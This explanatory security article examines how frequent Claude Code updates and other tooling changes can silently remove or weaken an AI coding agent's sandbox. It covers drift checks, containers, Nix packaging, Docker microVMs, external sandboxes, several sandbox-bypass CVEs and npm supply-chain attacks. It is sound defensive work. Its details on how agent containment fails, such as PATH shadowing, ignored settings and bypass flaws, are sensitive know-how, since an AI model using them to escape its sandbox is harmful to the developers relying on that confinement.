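Claude Code changes legitimately almost every day, which complicates checking for drift. Anthropic's changelog lists 26 releases in October 2026, on 21 different days, and five more from 1 to 10 November. Releasebot, which collects release notes from many companies, first recorded a later version, 2.1.333, on 1 December in its *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

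Releases from March to September seem to have come at about the same pace as in October. The weekly summaries that Anthropic (2026) published in those months each cover between three and eleven version numbers, most often six. These figures aren't exact counts of releases, since a vendor can skip a number.

An installation of Claude Code writes to six locations, including folders for downloads, lock files and the program's versions. If a monitor covered all six and raised one alert per release, Ana would get about 300 alerts a year at October's rate. If one release a year broke her sandbox, only one of those alerts would matter. An administrator responsible for 50 developers would have received 1,300 alerts in October. People who have dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts are likely to dismiss the next one too.

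The monitor could ignore any new file whose checksum is in Anthropic's signed manifest. This would remove most of the routine alerts, but it would also have hidden the claude-sandbox failure, since the extra copy was genuine.

A monitor works better if it alerts only on changes that an update shouldn't make. On Ana's machine, these include a new file at `~/.local/bin/claude`, a change to the wrapper and a new PATH line in the shell's start-up file. The folder of downloaded versions can then change every day without triggering an alert. The monitor checks only files, though, so it would miss a different PATH inside an editor or settings that an agent holds in memory.

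### Comparing settings with an approved copy

Apache Magpie is a framework of skills for coding agents. Some of its users handle reports of security flaws that aren't public yet, so its maintainers publish a detailed sandbox configuration and a tool that checks it.

Apache Magpie's *sandbox-lint* compares a project's Claude Code settings with an approved copy, called the baseline. It ignores the order of lists such as permitted network addresses, but any added or missing entry fails the check. It also applies fixed rules:

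- The sandbox must be on.
- Sandboxed commands can't read the home folder, apart from listed exceptions.
- Those exceptions can't include folders that usually hold login keys.
- The list of permitted network addresses can't contain a wildcard that allows every address.

The check runs on every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that touches the settings, the baseline or the tool itself. To change a setting, a contributor must make the same edit in both the settings and the baseline, which makes an accidental change easier to spot. A contributor who edits both files still has to follow the fixed rules, because sandbox-lint applies them to the baseline too.

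For Codex, sandbox-lint applies only fixed rules, so that projects can keep unrelated settings in the same files. An exact comparison is less convenient but can catch settings newer than the rules. On 20 October, Anthropic added `sandbox.allowNestedUserNamespaces`, which helps programs such as the Chromium browser run in the Linux sandbox. Anthropic warns that the setting also lets commands bypass the sandbox's file protections. The documented fixed rules don't cover this setting, but the exact comparison would flag it if someone added it to a project.

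sandbox-lint can't establish what happens on a developer's machine. Apache Magpie acknowledges that a maintainer could weaken the settings locally without opening a pull request. For agents such as Cursor, the tool checks only that two protective components are present, and a pass doesn't mean that the agent uses them.

### Matching settings and actual behaviour

Settings can look right when the sandbox isn't running. `claude remote-control` lets people work with sessions on their computer from another device. Until 14 October, it accepted a `--sandbox` option that Anthropic says "had no effect". Someone who checked their launch command would have found the option in place, but an action the sandbox should block would have succeeded unless the settings file had also turned the sandbox on. Anthropic removed the option, and the command now exits with an error if someone uses it.

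On 8 October, Anthropic fixed a similar problem in Claude Code hooks that rely on a language model's judgement. Some hooks that users had written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", were allowing the actions they should have blocked. Comparing the hooks with an approved copy wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Identical settings files can also impose different limits on different operating systems. Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` setting lists the Unix sockets that sandboxed commands may use, but Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that it works only on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code ignores the list and blocks all Unix sockets.

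Behaviour tests miss other problems because they cover only the actions they include. Magpie deliberately runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, outside Claude Code's sandbox because it needs a login that the sandbox blocks. If Ana tested the sandbox by trying to read a protected file with an ordinary command, the test would pass even if her settings exempted many other commands. A settings comparison would find an extra exemption immediately. It would also find a setting that allowed access to a folder of cloud login keys, even if that folder didn't exist on her machine yet.

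Magpie has a separate tool that tests behaviour. In a running session, it tries to reach the program that holds SSH keys, open a network port on the machine and connect to the container software's socket. Using both tools covers more than running either one twice.

The 18 fixed checks in claude-sandbox's `/verify-sandbox` command are more useful for detecting drift than the model's ten attempts to break out. If a fixed check gives Ana a different result from one month to the next, either the machine or the check has changed. A different result from a break-out attempt may only mean that the model tried something else.

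claude-sandbox's maintainer keeps these checks separate from the start-up hook partly because the 18-check file also serves as a summary of the threats, with a reason for each check. The separation also means that one coding mistake is less likely to make all the checks pass wrongly. The maintainer expects that a language model can keep the lists consistent cheaply.

Some faults are easier to catch in the wrapper's code than in a running session. The maintainer wanted the project's automated tests to confirm that the wrapper doesn't pass login tokens to the agent. On 14 June, those tests didn't yet check for GitHub or Anthropic tokens.

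Apache Magpie adds a status line to Claude Code that shows whether the session has a sandbox, and reads "NO SANDBOX" if it doesn't. Ana could notice this in the middle of a session, after a start-up warning had scrolled off the screen. But the status line depends on a script and an entry in her own settings. If she lost that entry, the line would disappear, and a missing line is easier to overlook than a warning.

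A company could also monitor how often the sandbox blocks something. On 21 October, Anthropic added an event to Claude Code's monitoring data for each action that the sandbox, a hook or a permission rule stopped. A developer whose count fell to zero might have lost their sandbox. Six days later, Anthropic stopped sending the event. Any administrator relying on it would have seen the counts fall to zero as developers updated, even though the developers' sandboxes still worked.

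### Running a check after each update

Magpie tells users to check for drift after each upgrade of the framework. The check looks for blocking rules missing from the user's settings, outdated copies of Magpie's scripts, and sandbox programs that need updating. Magpie's verification also fails if Claude Code is older than a minimum version.

Magpie also suggests running a weekly script that compares the sandbox program versions in its own list with each project's latest release. On Ubuntu 24.04, which comes with bubblewrap 0.9.0, the script still reports Magpie's chosen version, 0.13.1. It would presumably report the same version if bubblewrap were missing from the machine. The script is useful for planning upgrades but doesn't check whether the sandbox still works.

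Claude Code updates in the background, so Ana has no obvious moment to run a check. She could store the number of the last version she tested and compare it with the current version whenever a session starts. If they differ, she runs the full test before giving the agent any work. At October's rate, she would run at most 26 tests a month, compared with 31 for a daily check. The comparison belongs in a managed hook, like claude-sandbox's.

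Release notes can help Ana decide what to test, but they can't replace the test. Two of the 26 October entries contain only the words "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

Two machines running the same version of Claude Code can also behave differently, because they can have different feature flags. The program fetches these flags, which let Anthropic change some behaviour without a new release. No known public report connects a feature flag with a lost sandbox. On 6 November, Anthropic added an option to stop fetching the flags and use the built-in defaults.

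Other software can also cause drift while Claude Code stays at the same version. An Ubuntu upgrade could break bubblewrap, or another tool's installer could change the order of PATH. Ana therefore needs a scheduled check as well as the one after each update.

### How many sessions a failure affects

Suppose something removes Ana's sandbox at a random time, and she checks it once a week. On average, the failure happens halfway between two checks, so she finds it 3.5 days later. If she starts five sessions a day, an average of 17.5 sessions run without the sandbox.

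| Check | Average time to discovery | Average unconfined sessions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 17.5 | 35 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 2.5 | 5 |
| A working launch check that blocks | at the next launch | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that Ana works every day, spreads her sessions evenly, and repairs the sandbox as soon as she finds the problem. They also assume that the failure affects only new sessions and that every check detects it. If she works five days a week, the weekly average falls to 12.5 sessions.

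A less reliable check takes longer to find the failure. If checks are T days apart and each has a probability p of detecting it, the average time to discovery is:

```
T × (1/p − 1/2)
```

The first check after a failure comes half an interval later on average, and each miss adds a full interval. A weekly check that detects the failure half the time therefore takes an average of 10.5 days, or 52.5 sessions, to find it. A daily check that detects it only a quarter of the time takes an average of 3.5 days, the same as a weekly check that never misses.

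This calculation treats each check as a new chance to find the problem, which isn't always realistic. A settings comparison that can't detect a missing wrapper will miss it no matter how often it runs, but adding a behaviour test will help.

With the old claude-sandbox layout, a repair might not last, because each new release could put the extra copy back on PATH. Suppose Ana deleted that copy every Monday but left automatic updates on. October's releases were 1.2 days apart on average, so if her machine installed them promptly, her sandbox would have worked for only about one day a week. About 29 of her 35 weekly sessions would have run without it.

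Colleagues can discover a broken sandbox sooner by sharing their results. If seven developers each run a weekly check on a different day, someone on the team checks every day. If a release broke all their sandboxes at once, they would discover it after 12 hours on average, without running extra checks. This works less well if the failure depends on something that varies between machines, such as the order of folders on PATH.

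The launch check in the table has no unconfined sessions because it blocks work whenever the sandbox is missing. But if a hook fails to start, Claude Code normally lets the action continue. On 8 October, Anthropic added an option, `onFailure: "block"`, that stops the action if a hook can't start, times out or exits unexpectedly. Without it, an update that broke both the sandbox and the launch check could go unnoticed until Ana's next scheduled check.

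## Setups that keep containment through an update

Some setups deny the agent's updater write access to whatever enforces containment, which makes an update much less likely to remove the sandbox. Launch checks and scheduled checks, by contrast, find a missing sandbox only after something has removed it.

This rule has to cover the launch path as well as the sandbox. The failed claude-sandbox setup followed a narrow reading of the rule, because the self-updater never changed the wrapper or bubblewrap. It only put a file in a folder that the shell searched first. An updater that can write to Ana's home folder can usually change her launch path, because `~/.local/bin` and her shell's start-up file are both there.

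The sandbox also needs updates to fix faults in bubblewrap, Docker and the kernel. The rule only requires those updates to arrive by a different route from the agent's updates.

| Setup | Where the agent's update happens | What that update can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a container image | in an image build | the new image |
| Agent from Nixpkgs | in a package build | a new package folder |
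| Agent in a virtual machine | inside the virtual machine | its disk and any writable shared folders |
| Agent on the host, commands in an external sandbox | on the host | anything Ana can write to |

### Building the agent into an image

claude-container is a small project that runs Claude Code in a Docker container. On the host, `claude` is a shell function, a short script that the shell keeps in memory. It starts the container and shares the current project folder with it. Ana's SSH keys, passwords and other files stay out of the container.

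The project installed Claude Code from npm until a commit titled *Switch to native Claude Code installer and add update command* changed it to Anthropic's installer. When Docker builds the image, the installer puts the program in `~/.local/bin` as usual, and the next step copies it to `/usr/local/bin` and deletes the original. The copy is needed because the container gets a persistent home folder at start-up, which hides whatever the image had there.

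claude-container turns off the self-updater by setting the environment variable `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`. If that ever stopped working, a newer copy might appear in the container's `~/.local/bin` and stay there after later rebuilds. Ana could then be running a different version from the one in the image, but she would still be in the container. On the host, the same file would be deep inside claude-container's data folder, where her shell doesn't look.

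To update, Ana types `claude update` on the host. The project's script removes all its containers, deletes the image and builds a new one with the latest Claude Code. Docker creates new containers the next time she starts the agent.

This is less convenient than a background update:

- The script removes running containers too, so an update in one terminal ends the sessions in all the others.
- Tools that the agent installed in a container disappear, although the project files and the persistent home folder remain.
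- The build ignores Docker's cache and upgrades the image's other software, so a new Claude Code may come with a new Node.js. If Ana's tests then fail, either could be the cause.
- The script deletes the old image before it builds the new one. If the build fails, Ana has no agent until a later build succeeds.

The last of these is at least a case of failing closed, unless Ana gets impatient and installs Claude Code on the host.

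Docker and the host's kernel enforce the container's limits, and they update with the rest of the host's software. claude-container's script decides which folders to share. Docker can't change a container's shared folders after creating it, so if a new version of the script shared fewer folders, existing containers would keep their old access. Running `claude update` would apply the change, because it replaces every container.

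claude-container doesn't install Claude Code on the host, but it doesn't remove an existing copy either, so an unconfined copy may remain. In Ana's terminal, the shell function takes precedence over anything on PATH, but a scheduled job that doesn't load the function would run the host copy, which may also be updating itself. Ana can delete that copy because the container has its own. If she later loses the shell function, she will get "command not found" instead of an unconfined agent.

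Images also go out of date. HolyClaude is a ready-made container image that includes Claude Code, and ziweiwu (2026) pointed out in May that users had whatever version of Claude Code was current when the maintainer built the image. ziweiwu proposed running `claude update` inside the container at every start, with an option to turn this off. A failed update would leave a log entry but wouldn't stop the container from starting.

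The proposal follows the design rule, because the update stays in the container. But the image no longer determines the agent's version, so two colleagues who start the same image on different days can get different versions. A scheduled job can instead check for a new version every few hours and rebuild the image when it finds one.

### Disabling the self-updater in a package

Nixpkgs is the software collection for the Nix package manager. Nix puts each version of a package in its own read-only folder and gives the user links to the current one. To add a new version of Claude Code to Nixpkgs, a contributor updates the package's recipe. When a user upgrades, Nix adds a folder for the new version and points the links to it. The user can switch back if the new version causes problems.

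A program that updates itself doesn't fit this system. The Nixpkgs recipe therefore starts Claude Code through a short script that first sets `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`. A comment in an early version of the recipe noted that Anthropic hadn't documented the variable, so "this trick may not continue to work". The trick kept working, and Anthropic later documented the variable.

The comment was right about a real weakness, though, because the variable works only as long as Claude Code checks it. The read-only folder would stop the self-updater from replacing the packaged program even if Claude Code ignored the variable, but it wouldn't stop it from putting another copy in `~/.local/bin`. If Ana's shell found that copy first, the copy would start without the script that turns off updates and could keep updating itself.

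claude-container uses the same variable, but there a failure would affect only the version Ana runs. On a machine with the Nixpkgs package and a wrapper, it could affect whether she has a sandbox.

The package doesn't sandbox the agent, so Ana would still need a wrapper. A wrapper that is itself a Nix package can be more robust because it can start Claude Code by its full path. The shell would still search PATH for the wrapper, but the wrapper wouldn't have to search for the agent. Each upgrade would build a new wrapper that points to the new version. Ana would have to install the wrapper without separately installing the plain package, which also provides a `claude` command.

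Bubblewrap can also come from Nixpkgs, and then one upgrade may change both the agent and its sandbox. On Ubuntu, the Nixpkgs copy could cause the problem Codex had, where AppArmor allowed the system's bubblewrap but blocked a copy elsewhere. Ana should therefore test the sandbox after any upgrade, even if Claude Code's version stays the same.

The recipe's maintainers do most of the upkeep. They have to update the version number and checksum for each Claude Code release before Nix users can install it. This step also delays security fixes.

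### Running the agent in a virtual machine

Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own microVM, which Ana starts with a command such as `sbx run claude`. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the boundary is the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and doesn't depend on permissions inside the microVM. The proxy that checks network traffic runs on the host, where the login keys are also stored.

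An agent update can therefore change anything on the virtual machine's own disk without weakening the boundary. In April, Docker added Claude's download sites to the addresses the agent may reach by default, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github docker/sbx-releases v0.26.1*, so Claude Code can presumably update itself inside the virtual machine.

A sandbox keeps its software until the user deletes the sandbox, so two sandboxes on one laptop can contain different versions. New sandboxes start from a package that Docker calls a kit. Docker (2026) announced in its November release notes that the built-in agent names now refer to the newest published kit.

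People who build their own sandboxes need to check whether the starting image is still being rebuilt. Docker's *Base images for sandbox workloads* lists older images for ten agents or variants, but of these, Docker still rebuilds only the Claude Code ones. A custom sandbox based on the old Codex image will start with an increasingly outdated Codex unless its owner updates it.

#### When Docker's own tool updates

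Updates to `sbx` arrive separately from the agent's updates and matter more for containment, because `sbx` sets up the boundary. On Linux, for example, `sbx` prompts users to update it through apt or dnf, according to NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.25.0*.

An update doesn't always change existing sandboxes. In July, Docker (2026) introduced a shared store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents can reuse. New sandboxes could write to it by default, so an agent in one sandbox could change a script that an agent in another would later run. Docker now makes the store read-only by default, but existing sandboxes keep their earlier access until the user recreates them, even if the user has the latest version of `sbx`.

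Other updates change what a rule covers. On 11 November, Docker's network rules began ignoring capitalization in URL paths, and Docker told users to review any rules that relied on it. The same release fixed a bug in which a network port the user had closed could reopen after a restart.

The `sbx` command and the background service it relies on can also end up on different versions. Since August, the Windows installer has shut down the old service during upgrades to prevent this, and `sbx diagnose` checks for a mismatch.

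Vercel's command-line tool for hosted sandboxes runs on the developer's machine and chooses defaults such as the base image, so an outdated copy "silently keeps old defaults", according to Vercel. The tool now warns users when they create a sandbox with an outdated copy.

When an update breaks a virtual machine completely, the agent usually can't start. In *Docker Sandbox COMPLETELY changed in a minor update*, a Mac user reports that an existing sandbox failed to start after Docker Desktop updated itself from version 4.64 to 4.67. Restarting the background service didn't help, but going back to 4.64 did. The sandbox used Docker's older sandbox plugin, which is separate from `sbx`.

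Nothing in the report suggests that an agent ran unconfined. But the user decided to stay on 4.64 and stop automatic updates, so the software that enforces the boundary will no longer get fixes.

Rolling back `sbx` can be harder because a newer version may convert its local database to a format that older versions can't read. Docker's *Troubleshooting* says to recover by resetting `sbx`, which deletes every local sandbox.

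#### Copies and files outside the virtual machine

`sbx run claude` and `claude` are separate commands, so an agent update can't make `sbx run claude` start an unconfined copy. Ana could still type `claude` out of habit and start an unconfined copy she had installed on the host earlier. As with claude-container, she can delete the host copy because the virtual machine doesn't need it.

Docker suggests that users who aren't sure whether an agent is in a sandbox ask the agent. Trying an action that the virtual machine should block is a better test, because it doesn't depend on a model's answer. Whether the agent is in a sandbox matters because, as Docker's *Claude Code* explains, Docker starts Claude Code with permission prompts turned off. Anyone who copied that start-up option to a host terminal would have neither the sandbox nor the prompts.

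A sandboxed agent can still affect the host through project files, because `sbx run` lets it write directly to the host's project folder by default. Docker warns that some of those files, including Git hooks and the project's Claude Code settings, can later run commands on the host. If the agent added commands to those settings and Ana then opened the project with a copy of Claude Code on the host, the commands could run outside the sandbox.

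Docker's clone mode prevents this by making the repository read-only and giving the agent a private copy. Ana then fetches the agent's commits and reviews them before using them. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including Git-ignored files that contain passwords.

Helper programs that Ana registers to run on her own machine are also outside the boundary. Docker advises treating them as trusted software, and their updates deserve the same caution.

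#### The cost of a virtual machine

A virtual machine needs more memory and disk space than a container. Each sandbox has its own Docker service, and Docker says sandboxes don't share downloaded images. By default, the main disk can grow to 20 GB and the disk for Docker's data to 10 GB. Git commands can be slow in large projects, although a cache that Docker turns on by default helps.

Ana also has to sign in to a Docker account. Her personal Claude Code settings and hooks stay on the host, so a launch check defined there wouldn't run inside the sandbox. She would have to put any settings or hooks she needs in the project or the sandbox's image.

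Recreating a sandbox deletes the tools the agent installed there. It also deletes the agent's conversations, unless Ana has arranged to keep them. When Docker moved from container-based sandboxes to microVMs, it told users to list the packages in the old sandbox and build a new template that included them.

Other vendors have automated more of this work. NVIDIA's *How do I upgrade an AI coding agent's sandbox* (2026) describes a `rebuild` command for NemoClaw, its sandbox tool for the OpenClaw agent. The command backs up the workspace, removes login credentials from the backup, destroys the sandbox and creates a new one from the current image. It then restores the workspace and runs OpenClaw's diagnostic command.

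### Keeping the agent on the host

Willison's external sandboxes isolate the commands an agent runs but not the agent itself. Willison released three prototypes in November 2026 with the research lab Prime Radiant. One emulates a whole computer inside Node.js, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Quicksand, Microsoft's tool for running virtual machines. All three accept commands in the same format, so Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi can work with any of them.

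To use the first prototype, Ana would start the sandbox in one terminal, choose the folders it can access, and then start Pi in another terminal. She would start Pi with the option `--no-builtin-tools`, which turns off its own tools for running commands and handling files. She would also name an extension that replaces them with tools that send each request to the sandbox. The sandbox has no network access unless Ana allows particular sites.

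Willison also considered running the agent inside the sandbox. Keeping the agent outside avoids "weird behavior where the agent can modify itself or its direct environment" and makes the boundary easier to audit. Commands from the model run in a separate Linux system, so they can't edit the agent's program or the sandbox's rules.

But the agent's self-updater still runs on the host with Ana's permissions, because it isn't a command from the model. This setup separates the updater from the launch path less than the other three do. An update can't damage the Linux system, but it can change whether the agent uses that system. For instance, if a new version of Pi added a tool that `--no-builtin-tools` didn't cover, that tool would work directly on Ana's machine. There is no known report of this happening.

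If the sandbox server isn't running, Pi's commands should fail because its local tools are off. An accident can still happen without a second, unconfined copy, because Ana's only copy is unconfined whenever she forgets the options.

In Willison's example, typing `!uname -a` in Pi prints the name of the operating system that runs its commands. On a Mac, that should be Linux, which shows that the commands reach the sandbox but not which folders and sites the sandbox allows. Ana can change the network rules in a web page while the sandbox is running, so the command she used to start it may no longer match them.

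The sandbox's own updates come through package managers. The commands in Willison's example don't specify versions for Pi, the extension or the sandbox, so npm determines which ones are installed. Adding exact version numbers would let Ana test a combination and keep it. With Quicksand, the Linux system also comes as a package. Microsoft's *under the hood* describes optional packages that contain ready-made Ubuntu and Alpine images. Updating Linux on the host, if the host runs it, doesn't update the copy in the sandbox.

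Ana could bring this setup closer to the design rule by turning off the agent's self-updater and starting the agent from a script that only an administrator can edit. The script would specify the tested versions and always include the sandbox options. She would still have to use the script every time, and it would not apply to an agent installed elsewhere on the host.

The prototypes emulate a 32-bit computer, so they can't run programs that need a 64-bit processor, and emulation is generally slower than running software directly. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, expects more trouble from projects that depend on local databases and internal services. If the sandbox can't reach them, the tests fail, and developers may keep adding exceptions to the network rules "until isolation is gone". O'Shei doesn't report a case of this. The same pressure exists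 in a container or a virtual machine, and separating the updater from the sandbox doesn't prevent it, because the person adding the exceptions is allowed to change the rules.

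## What fast and delayed updates each risk

Turning off automatic updates is the simplest way to stop an update from breaking a sandbox, and claude-sandbox, claude-container and the Nixpkgs package all do it. But sandboxes have security flaws too, and when the sandbox is part of the agent, the fixes arrive in the agent's updates. Ana could stay on a version of Claude Code that she had tested, pass every check for drift, and still have a sandbox with a publicly known vulnerability.

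Waiting to update can also be safer, because people who update within an hour of a release are the first to receive any faulty or tampered version. Vendors do release faulty versions, and several times since 2025 intruders have published tampered versions of developer tools under the tools' real names.

### Fixes for flaws in the sandbox

In 2026, Anthropic published advisories on three flaws in Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lists all three in its own database:

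- The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) could let malicious code inside the sandbox run commands outside it.
- The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) could let an attacker write files outside the workspace. It has the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10.
- The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) could let a malicious project run code outside the sandbox on a Mac.

People on Claude Code's standard automatic updates received all three fixes without doing anything. Anthropic advised everyone else to update by hand. Anthropic's *Changelog* helps to date the fixes:

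| Flaw | Affected versions | Fix released | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25725 | all before 2.1.2 | 9 January | 6 February |
| CVE-2026-39861 | all before 2.1.64 | between 28 February and 4 March | 21 April |
| CVE-2026-55607 | from 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 | no later than 11 July | 24 July |

Automatic updates delivered the first fix 28 days before the advisory and the second about seven weeks before. People who update by hand, and only when given a reason, weren't given one until the advisory appeared. On that day anyone could also read how the flaw worked, so people who hadn't updated became easier targets.

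Backslash Security, a security vendor, says this mostly affects careful teams, which stay on a chosen version or update on a schedule: "The tighter you control change, the further behind you can fall." The dates support this argument, though a vendor has an interest in making the problem sound serious.

Picking a trusted old version wouldn't have helped either. Every version before 2.1.163 had at least one of the three flaws, because those up to 2.1.63 had the second and those from 2.1.38 onwards had the third. The third flaw arrived in an update some time between 28 January and 28 February. So even someone who installed every update immediately had a flawed sandbox for the first months of 2026, though with fewer flaws than someone who never updated.

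None of the advisories reports an attack that used these flaws. Reliably exploiting the second and third also required malicious content to reach the agent, for example in a stranger's project. This makes an attack less likely, but protection against such prompt injection is one of the main reasons to have a sandbox.

The flaws matter less to Ana while claude-sandbox is working, because the wrapper still confines the whole agent. If she lost the wrapper, the built-in sandbox would be the only one left, provided she had turned it on.

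### A fix without a release note

Anthropic also fixed a fourth flaw, in the sandbox's network limits, without announcing it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports a complaint from Aonan Guan, a security researcher who found the flaw. An attacker could have used it to send data to sites the user hadn't approved.

Guan says the flaw dates from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had already found the problem before Guan reported it. Anthropic published a fix on 27 March 2026 in sandbox-runtime, the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, and included it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. Counting from Guan's start date to the release date Anthropic gave, the flaw was in the product for 162 days.

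Guan complains that Anthropic didn't assign the flaw a CVE number or mention it in the release notes. Anthropic's changelog has no entry for version 2.1.88, going from 2.1.87 on 29 March to 2.1.89 on 1 April. It also has no entry for 2.1.64, which fixed the flaw with the maximum severity score. The entry for 2.1.2 lists a different security fix but not the sandbox fix. An administrator who read every line of the changelog would therefore have missed at least three of the four fixes.

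In an earlier flaw, a setting meant to block all network traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox's general release. The flaw had a CVE entry, but it was listed under sandbox-runtime, a name few people would have searched for. Guan told SecurityWeek that most Claude Code users don't know that library exists. A team that relied on the setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off", Guan said.

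Vendors sometimes withhold the details of a flaw so that users can update before attackers learn about it. The gaps between Anthropic's first two fixes and their advisories fit that practice. Secrecy is harder to justify for the unannounced fix, because the code change was public from 27 March, and an attacker who followed the library could have seen it four days before Claude Code users got the fix.

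For administrators, a rule based on age, such as replacing any version more than two weeks old, works better than waiting for the release notes to list a security fix, because the vendor may not announce every fix. The notes are still worth reading for changes that might weaken the sandbox, like November's change to mods.

### When the new version is faulty

The first well-known fault in Claude Code's updates was in the updater itself, in March 2025, soon after the product launched. According to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*, the updater changed protected system folders on machines where users had installed Claude Code with administrator rights. Some of these machines became unstable or crashed, and some users had to repair them from a separate rescue system. There is no public count of the people affected.

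Anthropic removed the faulty commands and linked to a troubleshooting guide. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Common installation issues* included a long recovery procedure for Linux machines with damaged system permissions, whatever the cause. The user starts the computer in recovery mode or from a USB drive, restores the owner and permissions of the system files, and may then have to reinstall packages. The guide also recommends an installation method that doesn't need administrator rights. Without those rights, the updater couldn't have changed the system folders.

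Anthropic quickly fixed two milder faults in 2026. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) describes one, which made the program use more and more memory. Anthropic identified the problem at 20:18 UTC on 31 January and told users at 21:06 to update to version 2.1.29.

Claude Code 2.1.120 crashed when a user resumed an earlier session. Pingoru's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's 25 April status notice, says that automatic updates would move affected users back to 2.1.119 at the next check. Anyone else could run `claude install 2.1.119`. Anthropic closed the incident after 50 minutes.

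Both remedies were further updates, so a person who installed the faulty version by hand and then left automatic updates off would have kept it until they heard about the problem. Delaying updates protects people from a bad release only if they haven't already installed it.

The manual fix for version 2.1.120 also carries a risk. If Ana ran that command in an ordinary terminal, it could stop the crash but leave her with a second copy of the agent that bypasses her wrapper.

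### When someone tampers with a release

A tampered release is worse than a faulty one because someone designed it to do harm, and updating again may not undo the damage. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 affected npm packages in three attacks. The cases below include two AI coding tools and two products from the makers of Nx, a tool for building software.

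In July 2025, an intruder got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant for VS Code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the code reached customers but couldn't run because of a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version, released 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using any remaining copies of 1.84.0 because they still contained the malicious code. AWS doesn't say how many people had installed the extension or how long 1.84.0 was available.

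The malicious Nx packages of 26 August 2025 searched developers' machines for sensitive data and published what they found. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* reports that the packages were available on npm for four hours. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that more than 1,400 public repositories contained stolen data.

Nx normally has about 6 million installs a week, an average of about 140,000 in four hours, though many of those would have been of older, unaffected versions. npm removed the malicious packages, and Nx told users to install a clean version, clear their package caches and revoke any exposed credentials. Nx now requires a person to approve each release.

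The unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding agent, caused less harm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the agent itself was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate and unrelated agent. The version was available for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. The security company StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026).

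Cline's maintainers released version 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the credential. The incident did not affect the editor extensions. Version 2.3.0 delivered no malicious code, as Cline emphasises, but it installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on people's machines without their knowledge. A wrapper written for Cline wouldn't cover OpenClaw. Updating Cline wouldn't remove OpenClaw, because npm treats it as a separate package.

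In the shortest of these incidents, on 18 May 2026, an intruder published a version of Nx Console, Nx's editor extension, that stole credentials. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, a maintainer removed it from Microsoft's marketplace 17 minutes after the upload, and it was gone from a second marketplace, Open VSX, after 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations of the tampered version.

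Activations and installs are different measures, and Nx and Microsoft hadn't reconciled the two figures. Hsu suggests Microsoft's count may leave out updates, in which case automatic updates would account for much of the difference. Nx advised everyone who had automatic updates on during those minutes to assume an attacker had compromised their machine.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period tells a package manager to ignore any version that is younger than a set age. In pnpm, an alternative to npm, the setting is in minutes, so this line in a project's configuration means seven days:

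```
minimum-release-age=10080
```

A delayed release channel has a similar effect for a single product. Either way, other people get the new version first, and the user hopes that someone will find any problem and withdraw the release before the wait ends.

Delaying an update can protect users from malicious packages that pass signature checks. Nx packages usually carry a provenance record, which is a signed statement of where a package was built. The August 2025 packages lacked this record, so checking for it would have caught them, but npm doesn't require one and installed them anyway. But the attack that led to the Nx Console incident used packages with valid records, because the intruders had published them through the real project's release system. Hsu concludes that delay was the only defence available to people installing those packages.

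The project through which the intruders got in had a seven-day waiting period for new package versions. On 11 May 2026, an Nx contributor installed the project's packages, including a malicious version of one published 77 minutes earlier. The waiting period should have blocked it, but the project was pinned to pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because pnpm has supported it only since version 10.16. Malware in the package then stole the credential that an intruder used a week later to publish the tampered extension.

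An outdated tool had therefore disabled a protection against new releases. Hsu recommends requiring pnpm 10.16 or later and making automated builds fail if they find an older version. Requesting a package released that day also tests the setting, since pnpm should refuse it.

pnpm's setting also covers only what pnpm installs. It wouldn't have delayed the Nx Console extension, which came through the editor, and it doesn't affect Claude Code's self-updater. If Ana wants a one-week delay for everything on her laptop, she has to set it separately for each route by which software arrives, and some of them may not offer one.

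### A one-week delay in both situations

If Ana always installed the newest version of Claude Code that was at least a week old, she would be about six versions behind at October's rate of release. The table compares this policy with updating at once and with updating only when an advisory appears.

| Event | Update at once | Update after a week | Wait for an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Nx packages, available for 4 hours | at risk | avoided | avoided |
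| Cline 2.3.0, available for 8 hours | at risk | avoided if the package manager skips deprecated versions | avoided |
| Nx Console 18.95.0, available for up to 36 minutes | at risk | avoided | avoided |
| CVE-2026-25725 | fixed 28 days before the advisory | fixed 21 days before | fixed on the day at best |
| CVE-2026-39861 | fixed at least 48 days before | fixed at least 41 days before | fixed on the day at best |
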